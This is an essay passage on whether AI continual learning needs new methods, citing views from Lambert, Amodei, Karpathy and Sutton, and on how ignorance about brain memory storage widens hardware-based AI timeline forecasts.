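Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, called continual learning a distraction for clever researchers. He thinks companies only have to keep scaling their systems to get something indistinguishable from human learning. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Both had an interest in being optimistic because Anthropic sells AI models, but the progress at Earthborne Rangers gives their view some support.

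Others expect the problem to require new methods. Karpathy thought the field was "three or four or five" big papers away from a solution. Liu sets a higher standard, which requires a system to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it is solving, and add what it learns without losing what it already knows.

Even Richard Sutton, who argued in *The Bitter Lesson* for general methods that use more computation, wants a different algorithm. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that he considers language models about a quarter of intelligence and catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The cure would build on continual backprop, a training method that repeatedly resets a few little-used parts of a network so it can keep learning. Sutton has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously.

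The evidence so far favours a mixture. Longer contexts need more memory chips, and better note-taking came with newer models, while Han and colleagues' gain came from changing one line of code. None of these required a theory of how brains form memories. If models need to learn by updating their weights to do a job for years, someone may still have to invent a method. But a sceptic then has to argue that the invention will take decades, which the speed of recent progress makes harder to believe than it was in 2022.

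### What ignorance does to a hardware estimate

Ignorance about memory does make brain-based hardware forecasts less certain. If Gallistel is right that neurons keep memories in molecules, an estimate that counts only synapses may be far too low. Underestimating the storage needed by a factor of a thousand would delay the forecast date by about 20 years if capacity doubles every two years, or by about 4 years if it grows fivefold each year. These calculations should use the growth rate of memory chips, which may improve more slowly than arithmetic speed.

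The estimate could just as easily be too high. Brains may store the same memory many times over, or use much of their machinery to keep cells alive, so a machine might need only a thousandth of the estimate. The hardware would then have been good enough about 20 years before the forecast date, and missing methods would explain any further delay.

Knowing little about memory can't support the essay's extremely confident forecast of less than 1% by 2050, because it is a reason to be less confident about the date. Someone who expects sufficient hardware in 2035, with capacity doubling every two years, could give a forecast that low only if they were 99% sure that they had underestimated the required capacity by a factor of more than 180.
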